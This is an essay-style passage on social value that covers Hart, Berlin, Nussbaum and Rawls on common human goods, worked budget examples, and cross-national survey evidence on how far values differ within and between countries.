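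A practice needs participants, but not everyone in a society has to take part. A chess move can be brilliant even if most people in the country don't know the rules. Raz observed that a small group of devotees can sustain a value, and that people can rediscover it from records after the practice has died out. So a value that depends on a practice doesn't necessarily depend on agreement throughout the society.

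Few people have both the voice and the desire to sing opera, so a village will probably have none, while a large nation may have enough for many companies. If some values depend on practices, a large society can create kinds of value that a village cannot, provided that the people who care about them can find one another.

How much opera is worth to the nation depends on more than whether opera is valuable. Raz held that a novel's value is unfulfilled if nobody ever reads it. Similarly, the storyteller's art may be just as good in the capital as in his village, but it does little for people in the capital until someone translates the stories or teaches them the language. His worth to the nation would then depend partly on how many people can come to enjoy his stories and how much the stories add to their lives.

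## The argument from needs and goods common to all humans

The storyteller would need a translator in the capital, but a midwife could start work there the next morning, because women give birth in the same way everywhere. Some philosophers think that enough human needs are like this for us to say what is good for a society without first asking what its members believe. The argument has three premises:

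1. All human beings share certain vulnerabilities and capacities. They bleed and go hungry, start life as helpless infants, and can learn and plan.
2. Whatever protects people from those dangers, or lets them use those capacities, is good for them whatever their culture.
3. A society is the people in it, so what is good for its members in this way is, other things being equal, good for the society.

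It follows that some things have social value in every society, whatever its size. Hardly anyone denies the first premise. The second needs defending because people sometimes refuse what would keep them alive, and the third because what is good for some members can be bad for others.

### What a society needs in order to survive

In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked whether there are rules that every society must have. Aristotle had thought that the human good includes cultivating the intellect, and Thomas Aquinas that it includes knowing God. Hart set both views aside as open to dispute and assumed only that most people, most of the time, want to go on living. He thought this wish so basic that our ideas of danger, harm, need and cure depend on it. For example, we say that someone who refuses to eat still needs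 food.

Hart then listed five obvious facts that give people who want to live a reason to have certain rules:

- People are vulnerable to attack, so they need rules against killing and injury.
- They are roughly equal in strength. Even the strongest person has to sleep, so nobody can dominate the others alone for long, and compromise pays.
- Their altruism is limited. Angels would not need rules, and devils would not keep them.
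- Food, clothes and shelter are scarce and take work to produce, so people need some form of property, though not necessarily private property.
- Their foresight and willpower are limited, so some will break rules that benefit everyone, and the rest need a way to stop them.

These facts could have been different. If people had shells that protected them from one another, or drew their food from the air as plants do, they would need different rules. Hart called what human beings need, given what they and their world are like, "natural necessity". *Opening Hart's Concept of Law* (1986) suggests that he ultimately based the content of social rules on it.

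Size changes how a society meets these needs. Hart thought that a very small, close-knit society might manage without organised punishment. He also thought that all but the smallest groups must divide their labour, which requires rules about sales and promises. So a village of 150 and a nation of 50 million both need a rule against murder, but the nation also needs police and a law of contract.

However, a society can survive without protecting everyone in it. Hart's examples included slave-owning societies and Nazi Germany. A system of rules needs enough people who accept it voluntarily, but they can oppress everyone else by force, even if they are outnumbered. Hart added that courts and officials make this oppression easier than it is in a simple society that lives by custom alone. To get from his facts to the good of a society as a whole, we have to add that every member counts, which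 the facts don't establish. But they do show that slaves are as easily injured as their owners, so anyone who says that protection is good for the owners has to admit that it would be good for the slaves too.

### Longer lists

The wish to survive explains why the midwife is valuable, but not why the storyteller is. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that people have much more in common. In a passage that appears in Shunya's Notes' *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007), he wrote that human values are many but finite, "let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26". We can understand why someone pursues a value we don't share, and imagine what might lead us to pursue it in their circumstances. An atheist, for example, can imagine wanting to pray after the death of a child. Berlin denied that this made him a relativist, because he did not think the choice between kindness and concentration camps was a matter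 of taste, like whether to have milk in one's coffee.

Berlin relied less than Hart on biological need. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Isaiah Berlin*, he believed that only a few of people's basic concepts are built in, and that many come from culture or theory. On his account, something counts as a human value because other people can understand why anyone would pursue it. That is a weaker test than the argument from common needs requires. I can understand why a duellist cares about his honour without thinking that duels do his society any good.

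Berlin called values universal if most people, in most places and at most times, have actually held them. In a 1999 essay on democracy, Amartya Sen instead called a value universal if people anywhere may have reason to hold it, whether or not they hold it yet. Gandhi, for example, thought everyone had reason to value non-violence. The argument from common needs has to use "universal" in Sen's sense, because in Berlin's sense it would be another appeal to shared values, though ones shared by nearly all of humanity.

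The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1987) tried to supply such reasons in *Non-Relative Virtues*. She followed Aristotle in starting from areas of life in which everyone has to act somehow, such as facing death, handling bodily appetites, sharing limited resources and putting up with insults. A virtue is whatever it takes to act well in one of these areas. Courage, for example, concerns fear of serious harm. Two societies with different ideas of courage are therefore giving rival answers to the same question. Nussbaum compared them to people who explain the same thunder differently, some by the actions of Zeus and others by physics.

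Martha Nussbaum suggested eight features that all human lives share: mortality, the body, pleasure and pain, the ability to learn, planning one's own life, infancy, fellowship with others, and humour. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she listed ten "central human capabilities" that every society should secure for each member to at least a minimum level. They include life, bodily health, imagination and thought, play, and some control over one's surroundings. A capability is a real opportunity, so a society can secure health care for people without making them see a doctor. The list also includes freedom of worship, and a storyteller contributes to imagination and play.

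Nussbaum thought that starting from the body had an advantage over asking people what they want, because people who have gone without something for long enough may stop wanting it. Suppose women in a poor district have never met a trained midwife and tell a pollster that they can do without one. If we add up the preferences they report, a midwife is worth little there, but she may be worth more there than anywhere else in the country by Nussbaum's standard.

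Nussbaum accepted that even if everyone faces the same questions, there may be no single set of right answers. Friends in England and friends in ancient Athens have different customs about visiting, and both sets of customs can be good ways of being friends. She expected debate to eliminate bad answers and perhaps leave several acceptable ones. One bad answer is a law in the Greek city of Cyme that automatically convicted a person accused of murder if the accuser produced enough of his own relatives as witnesses.

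### Why free people go on disagreeing

John Rawls also looked for goods that people with different ways of life could all use, but he did not want his theory to depend on an account of human nature. In *Political Liberalism* (2005, first published in 1993), he observed that a follower of Aquinas thinks everyone wants above all to see God, while a Marxist thinks people aim at a kind of self-realisation. Such accounts are as disputed as religions, so Rawls started from what people need as citizens. Whatever else they want, they can use what he called primary goods: basic rights and liberties, a free choice of occupation, access to positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. For example, a worshipper at the shrine and a neighbour who wants to close it can both use money and free speech to campaign for their side.

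Rawls expected people in a free society to go on disagreeing about religion and morality. In a passage that *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* quotes, he called a variety of reasonable but incompatible doctrines "the normal result of the exercise of human reason" under free institutions. The evidence on religious and moral questions is complicated, and people weigh it and the values involved differently, so they can all think carefully and still reach different conclusions. Rawls called the sources of such disagreement the burdens of judgment. He thought a government could keep everyone to one religion or philosophy only by oppression. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) had described a society whose members all accepted the same liberal philosophy, but he later decided that no such society was possible.

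If Rawls was right, disagreement comes more from freedom than from population size. People in a free town of 2,000 should come to differ about religion in time, while an empire of 200 million may keep to one faith, at least outwardly, if its police enforce it. The Hutterites choose baptism as adults and still agree, but this is partly because members who lose their faith can leave the colony. A state cannot rely on dissenters leaving, because most people stay in the country where they were born. Population size does have an indirect effect. Rawls also thought that people's judgements differ because their lives have differed, and that lives differ more in a modern society with many occupations and groups, which is close to Durkheim's view of the division of labour.

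The explanation doesn't require Berlin's belief in many separate values, since even utilitarians can disagree about what makes people happy. *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* reports the philosopher Charles Larmore's view that the burdens of judgment let liberals avoid relying on value pluralism.

People who disagree in this way may still accept the same political principles for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus and discussed in *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus* (1989). One citizen might support religious freedom because she believes God wants people to come to him freely. She can rank salvation far above politics and still refuse to impose her religion by law. Another might support it because he thinks no one has authority over anyone else's conscience. The two then share a standard for judging institutions, though not for judging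 how to live.

This consensus includes only the doctrines that Rawls counted as reasonable, which excludes any that reject equal basic liberties. He accepted that every real society contains many unreasonable doctrines, so the agreement he described is not unanimous, and it is partly true by definition. His theory also depends more on shared values than Nussbaum's does, because an overlapping consensus exists only if enough citizens are willing to treat one another as equals, whereas people need food whatever their principles. A nation of 50 million might meet that condition, while a village ruled by its priests would not.

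### A clinic or a shrine

People who agree on a list of goods can still disagree about a budget. Suppose a town of farmers and herders has £1 million to spend. Both groups value health and worship, and they agree on how to score each spending plan for each good, from zero to ten. But the farmers give 70% of the weight to health and 30% to worship, and the herders do the opposite.

| | Health | Worship | Farmers' total | Herders' total |
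|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a clinic | 8 | 0 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Restore the shrine | 0 | 8 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Buy an ambulance | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Gild the shrine's dome | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The farmers and the herders have the same list of values, but the farmers put the clinic first and the herders put the shrine first. People can rank a longer list in even more ways. The smallest of Berlin's numbers is 26, and people could rank that many values in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways.

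People who agree on the headings often disagree once someone has to spend money, as critics of common goods can object, but they still agree on some choices. Even without weights, the clinic ranks above the ambulance, and restoring the shrine ranks above gilding its dome, because in each pair the better plan does more under one heading and no less under the other. The farmers and the herders also both prefer the clinic and the ambulance to the gilded dome, as would anyone who gives health between 30% and 70% of the weight. That settles four of the six possible comparisons. The result is a partial ranking, like those Sen obtained from rough comparisons between people, and it leaves open only whether restoring the shrine is better than the clinic or the ambulance.

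Without weights, adding goods to a list makes it harder to rank options. If two plans are equally likely to be ahead under each heading, independently of the other headings, the chance that the same plan is ahead under all of them is one in two with two headings, one in 128 with eight (the length of Nussbaum's first list), and one in 512 with ten. In practice the headings are far from independent, because a civil war or a cholera epidemic makes people worse off in nearly every way at once. We can therefore use a long list to judge that such disasters are bad for a society, but often not to choose between ordinary budgets. Using only Hart's aim of survival would settle more comparisons, but it would ignore everything else that people care about.

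Nussbaum's minimum levels provide another way to decide. She held that a society can't make up for too little of one capability with more of another. If the town already has somewhere to worship, and the nearest doctor is a day's journey away, the clinic should come first, without anyone having to decide how much health matters compared with worship in general. But the herders can ask who set the minimum levels. And if the town is below the minimum for both and can afford only one building, the rule doesn't determine which to build. Lisowska describes the capability approach as accepting that such goods can't be measured on a common scale and that there are many equally acceptable ways of pursuing them. On that view, two towns in the same position could make opposite choices without either being wrong.

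Primary goods raise the same difficulty. Rawls gave basic liberties priority over income, which avoids weighing one against the other, but Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1973 that anyone who combines several primary goods into one index still has to weight them. Rawls counted the weighing of values among the burdens of judgment, and thought that citizens could rarely expect unanimity and would have to vote. But the result can depend on who happens to live in the town. If the farmers have a majority of three, the clinic wins, but the shrine would win if one farming family of four moved away, even though the town's needs would hardly have changed.

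The weighting objection therefore rules out a complete ranking. It does not refute the claim that the clinic and the shrine both have value to the town, which the farmers and the herders accept. The objection also does not depend on the size of a society, since a married couple can disagree in the same way about how to spend an inheritance.

### Whose outlook a list carries

Another objection is that a list of common human goods may look universal only to people who share its author's culture. Nussbaum stated this objection at length and thought it the most serious threat to her position. What people fear in death depends on what they think death is. Epicurus's followers argued that people learn to want luxurious fish and meat. The French historian Michel Foucault found that the ancient Greeks treated sexual desire much like hunger and thirst, as a drive to master, and attached little moral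 importance to whether a man's partner was male or female. The Stoics even claimed that babies learn to think pain is bad because adults rush to comfort them when they cry.

Nussbaum granted that culture shapes everyone's experience, but replied that we are born with human bodies, that any baby could have grown up in any culture, and that dietary needs differ little between ethnic groups. She called the Stoic story highly implausible, and newborns do pull away from a pinprick before anyone could have taught them to. She added that people from different parts of the world can discuss hunger as a common problem, and that traditional societies often adopt a foreign technique because they see that it solves a problem of their own.

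These replies are convincing about hunger and pain but less so about some of Nussbaum's other items. She admitted that it was somewhat bold to call humour part of any fully human life, and her account of infancy draws on the psychoanalysis of Sigmund Freud and Melanie Klein, which many psychologists reject. Two of Aristotle's areas of life concern the use of private property, which Hutterites don't have. Nussbaum left open whether generosity belongs on the list, since people could live without private possessions. She suggested that debate might, for example, rule out views of human worth that depend on original sin, but hundreds of millions of Christians would say that this takes sides. So a list is most likely to reflect one culture's outlook when its author not only names an area of life but also says how to live well in it.

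*Friendship as a Non-Relative Virtue* tried out Nussbaum's method by comparing Aristotle's account of friendship with one based on contemporary understandings, and found the resulting dialogue promising. That is a fairly easy test, because Aristotle influenced much of what later Europeans wrote about friendship. A comparison with Confucian accounts, in which many of the most important relationships are unequal, would be a harder one.

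The origin of a list also doesn't show that it is wrong. Semmelweis found in Vienna that handwashing protects mothers in childbirth, and it protects them everywhere else too. Critics who suspect that a particular item is merely Western have to show that people elsewhere can do without it and be no worse off. This would be easy for some table manners and very hard for clean water. The list that remains after such a test may not be much longer than the thin morality that Walzer allowed.

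### Disagreements that turn on facts

Some disagreements that seem to be about values are really about facts. Suppose the herders give health the same 70% of the weight as the farmers do, but believe that prayer at the shrine cures the sick. If they score the restored shrine at five for health instead of zero, its total is

0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.9,

which beats the clinic's 5.6. They vote exactly as they did before, but now good records of who recovered might change their minds. Nobody can tell from the votes alone which kind of disagreement the town has. Someone would have to ask the herders whether they would still choose the shrine if prayer cured nobody.

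The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2018 that people are much too quick to see fundamental differences of value. He was answering the blogger Ozy, who had written that conservatives differed in their goals and not only in their means, and that by Ozy's own values about half the country was evil. Alexander's most extreme example was the hijackers of 11 September 2001. He argued that a person with ordinary values might act as they did if that person believed that the hijackers' form of Islam was literally true, that the West was destroying it and that a spectacular attack would start a worldwide uprising. He said he had no idea how far this was true of the actual hijackers.

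The example also shows a limit of the argument. Whether God commands people to worship at the shrine is a question of fact, but no evidence that both worshippers and opponents accept could settle it, so calling their dispute factual brings them no closer to agreement. People may also believe a claim because it supports what they already value, and then better evidence may just lead them to find another claim.

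Alexander had a second argument, that most differences of value are matters of degree. Americans who say that foreigners matter as much as their fellow citizens almost never propose spending the budget of Medicaid, the public health programme for the poor, on clinics in Africa. Some of those who say that a country should look after its own people supported sending help to Japan after the tsunami of 2011. Nearly everyone cares about both groups, though not in the same proportions. He also observed that liberals and conservatives had changed their positions on immigration within about a decade, and put this down to political convenience. (Some of the change may have come from people switching parties, in which case the parties' positions moved more than anyone's values did.)

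But the farmers and the herders also differ only by degree, and that is enough to divide them over the clinic. Alexander conceded this when he wrote that the foreign aid budget still has to be a specific number, and that people with different principles have to fight over what it should be. His second argument does support the hope of compromise, because two groups that care about the same things in different proportions can usually find a plan that both prefer to doing nothing.

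He also admitted that some disagreements about values seem fundamental. He and a former girlfriend agreed on nearly every political and social question, but after perhaps a dozen debates they were no closer to agreeing on whether it is good to create extra happy people. He was more confident that he and she differed in their fundamental values than that he and the hijackers did.

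## How far societies differ in their values: survey evidence

Scott Alexander could compare his values only with those of people he knew or had read about, while surveys compare whole countries. If the people of each country agreed with one another and differed from foreigners, each country might have its own scale of ends, and two countries would have trouble finding a common standard. If people disagree with their compatriots about as much as with foreigners, countries are easier to compare, but it is doubtful whether a country is a community with shared values.

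### Splitting variation into two parts

Researchers usually measure how much people's answers vary by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. They can split it into a part due to differences between countries' averages and a part due to differences among people in the same country. Suppose two people in each of two countries rate the importance of tradition from 0 to 10.

| | Ratings | Average |
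|---|---|---|
| **North** | 2 and 6 | 4 |
| **South** | 4 and 8 | 6 |

The overall average is 5. The four ratings are 3, 1, 1 and 3 away from it, so the variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. Each country's average is 1 away from the overall average, which contributes 1 to the variance. Each person is 2 away from their own country's average, which contributes 4. So 20% of the variance is between the countries and 80% is within them.

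If many countries had the same split, two people from different countries would typically differ by only about 12% more than two people from the same country, since √(100/80) is about 1.12.

Differences between countries can matter, though, even when they account for a very small share of the variation in people's values. Suppose 60% of people in North and 40% in South want to keep the shrines open. The country they live in accounts for only 4% of the variation in their opinions, but a referendum would keep the shrines open in North and close them in South.

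The split also doesn't measure how much people disagree. If everyone rated kindness at 9 or 10, nearly all the variation might be within countries, even though everyone would agree that kindness is very important.

### Value priorities around the world

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three sets of data, each with a different way of measuring values:

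- the Schwartz Value Survey, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries
- the World Values Survey, with 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries.

Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Values related to autonomy, relationships and competence were highly important everywhere, and people largely agreed about them. Values also varied much more within countries than between them. They concluded that the results refute strong claims that culture determines people's values.

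For a value to be distinctive of a national culture, people in the country have to agree about it and people elsewhere have to see it differently. Only conformity values, such as obedience and politeness, seemed likely to meet both conditions.

The way people answer questionnaires might have hidden larger differences. A moderately religious man in a very devout country may compare himself with his neighbours and report that religion isn't especially important to him, while an equally religious man in a secular country reports that it is. The two countries would then look more alike than they are. Fischer and Schwartz checked for such comparisons and for differences in how people use rating scales, and ruled out both as explanations of their results.

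*A New Way to Look at the Data* used a later round of the World Values Survey, with 86,272 people in 60 countries, to compare people by sex, age, education, income and religious denomination as well as by country. Its subtitle calls the similarities between groups "large and important".

### Countries and occupations

Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies of four values that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede had used to compare countries. The four are how far people accept inequalities of power, whether they put themselves or their group first, whether they prize competition over care, and how nervous uncertainty makes them. Differences between countries accounted for 16% to 21% of the variation in these values, and the rest was within countries.

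These figures could be too high or too low for individuals, because each data point was the average of a sample, such as a group of nurses or managers. Averaging removes the disagreement inside each group, so individuals probably vary more within countries than these figures suggest. In Hofstede's data, country accounted for only 4.2% of the variation in people's answers.

On the other hand, people sometimes answer carelessly, or differently on different days, and their errors count as variation within a country. Taras and colleagues did not correct for this, because most of the studies didn't report how reliable their measures were. If half of the variance within North and South were error, the real variance within them would be 2 instead of 4. The share of variation between the two countries would then rise from a fifth to a third, but most of the variation would still be within them.

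People's jobs were sometimes a better guide to their values than their country was. Seven broad occupations accounted for about half of the variation in how far people accept inequalities of power. For competition and care, country accounted for more of the variation (18.5%) than occupation did (12.8%). Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. They also point out that a company's mailroom and executive suite may have very different cultures, even in the same building.

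Taras and colleagues also argue that economic freedom, inequality and corruption distinguish cultures better than borders do. This is less convincing, because these are characteristics of countries. All samples from one country in one year have the same economic freedom score, so grouping them by that score shouldn't separate them better than grouping them by country and year. Yet economic freedom accounted for close to half of the variation in how far people accept inequalities of power, far more than country did. The difference may arise because some countries changed over the decades, because Taras and colleagues merged some countries into regions, or because the two calculations used different samples.

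The large variation within countries helps the case for one standard of social value across many countries. If people nearly everywhere give high importance to autonomy, relationships and competence, a standard that includes these will not be foreign to any country in the surveys. The variation is a problem for the view that a thing can have value to a nation only if the nation shares values. Defenders of that view could reply that a nation needs to agree only on a few important values. But the values that people agree on most are largely the ones that other nations also hold, so they give no reason to limit social value to a single nation.

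### Culture without agreement

In *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture* (2014), Schwartz accepted that his findings with Fischer challenge the usual idea of culture as a system of shared meanings. He proposed that a society's culture is a set of values that underlies and justifies how its institutions work. On this account, culture is external to individuals and doesn't require them to agree.

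If a country's schools rank children by competitive exams and its firms pay people by results, ambition is part of its culture in Schwartz's sense, even when many parents and workers dislike being ranked. Schwartz still thought researchers could infer a culture from the average of individuals' values, because institutions partly shape what people believe and how they behave.

This explains how a divided nation can have a recognisable culture, but it doesn't give the nation a scale of ends. A country may reward ambition in its schools and treat people according to need in its hospitals, yet have no institution that decides which matters more. Even if all its institutions favoured ambition, that would not show that ambition makes people's lives better. Anderson's theory had the same weakness. A national average may also describe hardly anyone when people are evenly split, as with the average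 rating of five for the shrine.

The psychologist Patricia Greenfield replied to Schwartz in *Sociodemographic Differences Within Countries Produce Variable Cultural Values* (2013). She argued that people's values adapt to their circumstances, such as wealth, education and whether they live in a city. Every country contains people in very different circumstances, so their values differ. People in similar circumstances in different countries should have similar values. On her view, the group that shares values need not be a nation.

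Greenfield's theory gives a reason to expect people in a remote village to agree more than people in a city do. She thought people put more emphasis on the group in isolated, rural, poor and ethnically uniform communities, where they grow their own food and teach children at home. As people move into cities and trade for a living, they come to value being distinctive and so grow less alike. She cites the increasing variety of American children's names over more than a century, and a Maya community in Mexico where ways of learning became more individual as people turned from subsistence farming to commerce. Small communities often meet several of her conditions, though population size isn't one of them.

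She also predicted that differences between countries had shrunk, because almost every country had become more urban and built up a school system, and that differences within countries had grown, because the gap between rich and poor had widened. She thought this helped explain why Hofstede treated countries as the units of agreement in 1980, while Fischer and Schwartz found so much disagreement within them in 2011. But people's country already accounted for very little of the variation in Hofstede's data, so the comparison doesn't support her prediction. It reflects a change in what researchers emphasised, and it isn't clear that people's values changed too.

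### Countries that moved apart

The World Values Survey allows a better test of Greenfield's prediction. It included the same 40 questions about values in all seven rounds between 1981 and 2022, and 76 countries took part at least twice, with 406,185 respondents in total. For each question, we can see whether countries' average answers became more or less spread out from round to round.

Countries' averages became more spread out on 27 of the 40 questions. The seven questions on which they diverged most were mostly about personal freedom. Six asked whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified, and the seventh asked whether obedience is an important quality in a child. The spread grew by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for obedience.

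Australia and Pakistan illustrate the change. For divorce, the figures are average answers on a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable).

| | Australia, first survey | Australia, latest survey | Pakistan, first survey | Pakistan, latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chose obedience as an important quality in a child** | 39% | 18% | 32% | 49% |
| **Average answer on divorce** | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

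Australians at first valued obedience slightly more than Pakistanis did, but the two countries then moved in opposite directions. Both became more tolerant of divorce, but Australians changed much faster, which widened an already large gap.

Most of the divergence was between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Growing rich did not have the same effect everywhere. Income per person rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020 in both Canada and Hong Kong, but the average answer on homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The two became much closer on whether responsibility is an important quality in a child. The share of people who thought so rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada.

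The divergence slowed in later rounds. Among 33 countries that took part in all three decades, values were more distinctive in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, but there was no clear difference between the two later decades. Neighbouring countries became more alike. The link between geographical closeness and similarity of values was more than twice as strong in the last round as in the first.

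Disagreement grew within some countries and shrank within others, with no general trend. So both halves of Greenfield's prediction fail for this period, at least on these questions. She may still be right about the past two centuries, which saw much larger changes in how people live.

Countries whose people agreed more with one another tended to have slightly more unusual values by world standards. Swedes and Norwegians largely agree in accepting divorce and abortion, while people in China and Ghana have come to agree on different values. India and South Africa are more divided, and their averages are closer to those of the rest of the world. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because if a country's average on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.95, nearly everybody must have answered close to 1, while an average of 0.5 is possible with any amount of disagreement. Both a small country like Norway and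 a very large one like China can be relatively united.

### How both findings can be true

Countries' average values can diverge widely while most of the variation remains within countries. Suppose differences between countries account for 5% of the variation in answers about homosexuality. If the standard deviation of the countries' averages grows by 141%, the variance between countries becomes 2.41², or about 5.8, times as large. If the variation within countries stays the same, the share between countries rises from 5% to 5 × 5.8/(5 × 5.8 + 95), or about 23%, which leaves more than three-quarters of the variation within countries.

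The surveys also ask about different things. According to the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), researchers have usually measured values by asking for people's attitudes in particular areas of life, such as religion, morality, politics and work. Schwartz's questionnaires ask about broader motivations that might lie behind those attitudes. An Australian and a Pakistani may both care a great deal about their families but disagree about divorce, because they have different beliefs about whether children suffer more when unhappy parents separate or stay together. So countries can agree on priorities but not on laws, just as the herders and the farmers gave health the same weight, but the herders voted against the clinic because they trusted prayer to cure the sick.

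### Moral rules in sixty societies

National surveys rarely separate out the small traditional societies that anthropologists study. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) therefore draws on anthropologists' descriptions, from an archive that covers societies ranging from hunter-gatherer bands to modern states. It uses a sample that other researchers had designed to be as representative as possible, made up of 60 societies from around the world.

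The researchers tested a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and looked for signs that the people described thought any of the seven good or bad. They found 962 such judgements, and 961 were favourable.

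The exception was the Chuuk of Micronesia, who were said to admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated by others. But seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk showed approval of respecting property.

Curry and colleagues found evidence for an average of 4.4 of the seven rules in each society. They found respect for property in 90% of societies, help for family in 78%, help for the group in 73%, reciprocity in 72%, deference in 58%, bravery in 53% and fairness in only 15%. Where a rule was missing, the anthropologists had not recorded a judgement for or against it. Fairness probably scored so low because the researchers counted only the division of something in dispute and left out general praise for sharing.

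The results are good evidence against the claim that any moral rule is as likely to be condemned in one society as praised in another. They also fit Hart's argument that every society needs some form of property and most need rules about promises. But they are weaker evidence of shared values than they may seem.

The method favoured positive results. The coders could count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, even though those phrases may be the anthropologist's own. The anthropologists also described what a people such as the Chuuk thought, as though all of them agreed. Such descriptions can show that a society has a rule, but not how many of its members accept it.

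The rules are also broad enough to cover behaviour that sets people against one another. Helping one's family included caring for a frail relative and avenging a relative's death. Two families that both believe in avenging relatives may kill each other because of that shared value. Respecting property included not stealing "from your group at least", so a village that raids its neighbours could still meet the description. In a larger society, a rule that protects a villager from his neighbours may not protect a stranger. The rules can conflict within one society too. The researchers found 18 further cases of conflict, nine of them between helping family and helping the group, and a list of rules doesn't settle how much weight each should have.

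The study took its seven rules from the theory, so it could find agreement only about those seven. They include no separate rule against killing, which Hart put first. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticises the theory for neglecting disgust and ideas of purity, which matter to people who object to a shrine because they think its rituals defile the town. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether theories of universal morality cover all the moral concerns of non-Western societies, and starts instead from traditional lists of acts believed to bring divine punishment. A study that leaves such concerns out will miss some of the matters on which societies differ most.

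Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the research to the whole archive, which covers 256 societies. They counted words because reading so many descriptions by hand would have taken too long. They and five colleagues listed words and phrases associated with keeping or breaking each of the seven rules, then used a database of related words to find more. They removed many that didn't fit. For example, they left "own" out of the property list because it also appears in phrases such as "her own family".

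The second study again found evidence of most of the rules in most societies and in every region, with minor variations by region and by how people got their food. The word counts also agreed reasonably well with the earlier coding by hand. But a word count mainly shows how much an anthropologist wrote about a subject. "They never forgive a thief" and "they see nothing wrong in being a thief" both contain "thief", a word for someone who breaks the property rule. The second study used the same archive as the first, so it can't correct for anything the anthropologists misunderstood or failed to record.

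### Whether people are answering the same question

Comparisons between countries depend on how well the survey questions work in each one. In *Sociodemographic variations of belief in life after death across 22 Countries*, researchers tested their questions in every country and interviewed people about how they understood them, but still warned that translation, local norms and different ways of using the answer scale might explain some of the differences between countries.

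These problems matter more for claims about how far apart two countries are at any one time than for the other findings. If a translator chooses too strong a word for "justifiable", everybody in that country will seem stricter. Such mistakes usually make countries look more different than they are, so they are unlikely to explain why Fischer and Schwartz found so little difference. They are also unlikely to explain the growing gap between Australia and Pakistan, unless the translation changed between surveys.

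People also use scales differently. Schwartz's shorter questionnaire has 21 descriptions of people, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends subtracting each respondent's own average before comparing people's priorities. Suppose Ada's average is 5 and she gives 6 to kindness, while Ben's average is 3 and he gives 4 to kindness. Both score 1 above their own average, so kindness has the same priority for each. The correction is useful if Ada just tends to pick high numbers. But if she cares more than Ben about nearly everything, it removes a real difference. Corrected scores can show that two nations rank their values alike, but not that they hold them equally strongly.

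The form of a question can also make a difference in ranking look like a difference in values. The World Values Survey gave people a list of qualities in a child and asked them to choose no more than five as important. An Australian who left out obedience, as 82% did, may still want obedient children but think that five other qualities matter more.

Agreement can also be misleading. Two fathers may both say that freedom is very important, but one means that his daughter may marry whom she likes, and the other means that the government may not tell him whom his daughter should marry. If a daughter runs away with a man her father dislikes, the two will probably disagree about whether the police should bring her back. Researchers can learn more by asking about such a case than by asking about freedom, but they then have to make sure that people in each country make the same assumptions about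 the daughter, the police and the law.

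## Comparing social value between a small society and a large one

Suppose a new well gives each of 200 villagers 10 units of benefit, and a faster postal service gives each of a nation's million citizens 0.1. The village gains 2,000 units in total and the nation gains 100,000, so the postal service produces fifty times the total benefit of the well. But the average villager gains a hundred times as much as the average citizen. People who accept all these figures can still disagree about which is worth more to its society.

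### Totals and averages

The total measures how much good something does, and the average measures how much it does per member. If the well and the postal service cost the same and a donor can pay for only one, the donor does more good by choosing the postal service. A family deciding where to live would care more about the averages. If the costs differ, the donor also needs to know the benefit per pound. If the well costs £10,000 and the postal service £1 million, each pound brings 0.2 units in the village and 0.1 in the nation.

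Neither the total nor the average gain depends on shared values. One villager may want water for her goats and another for ritual washing, and each may think the other's purpose silly. We can still add up or average their gains if we have a common unit, or a rough one of the kind Sen allowed.

The difference between totals and averages may explain why "value to society" seems to fade as a society grows. Suppose a midwife saves one mother's life every ten years. She does the same amount of good whether she lives in a village of 150 people or a nation of 50 million, but her contribution per member is about 333,000 times smaller in the nation. Everyone in the village also knows the woman she saved, while hardly anyone in the nation has heard of that woman. The midwife's value to the nation can therefore seem negligible or meaningless, even though the same benefit has only been divided by a larger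 number.

Totals are a poor way to compare how well societies are doing. China has more total happiness than Iceland, and more total pain, because it has more people. Averages are flawed too, because a village that drives out its poorest families raises its average income without making anyone who remains richer.

An average over several societies can also count either each society once or each person once. Suppose one country has a million people with an average income of $60,000, and another has 100 million with an average of $3,000. The average is $31,500 if each country counts once, but about $3,560 if each person does. Anyone calculating the average has to decide whether the members of the larger community are countries or people, and this choice can affect the result more than any disagreement about values.

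### Carrying a value from one country to another

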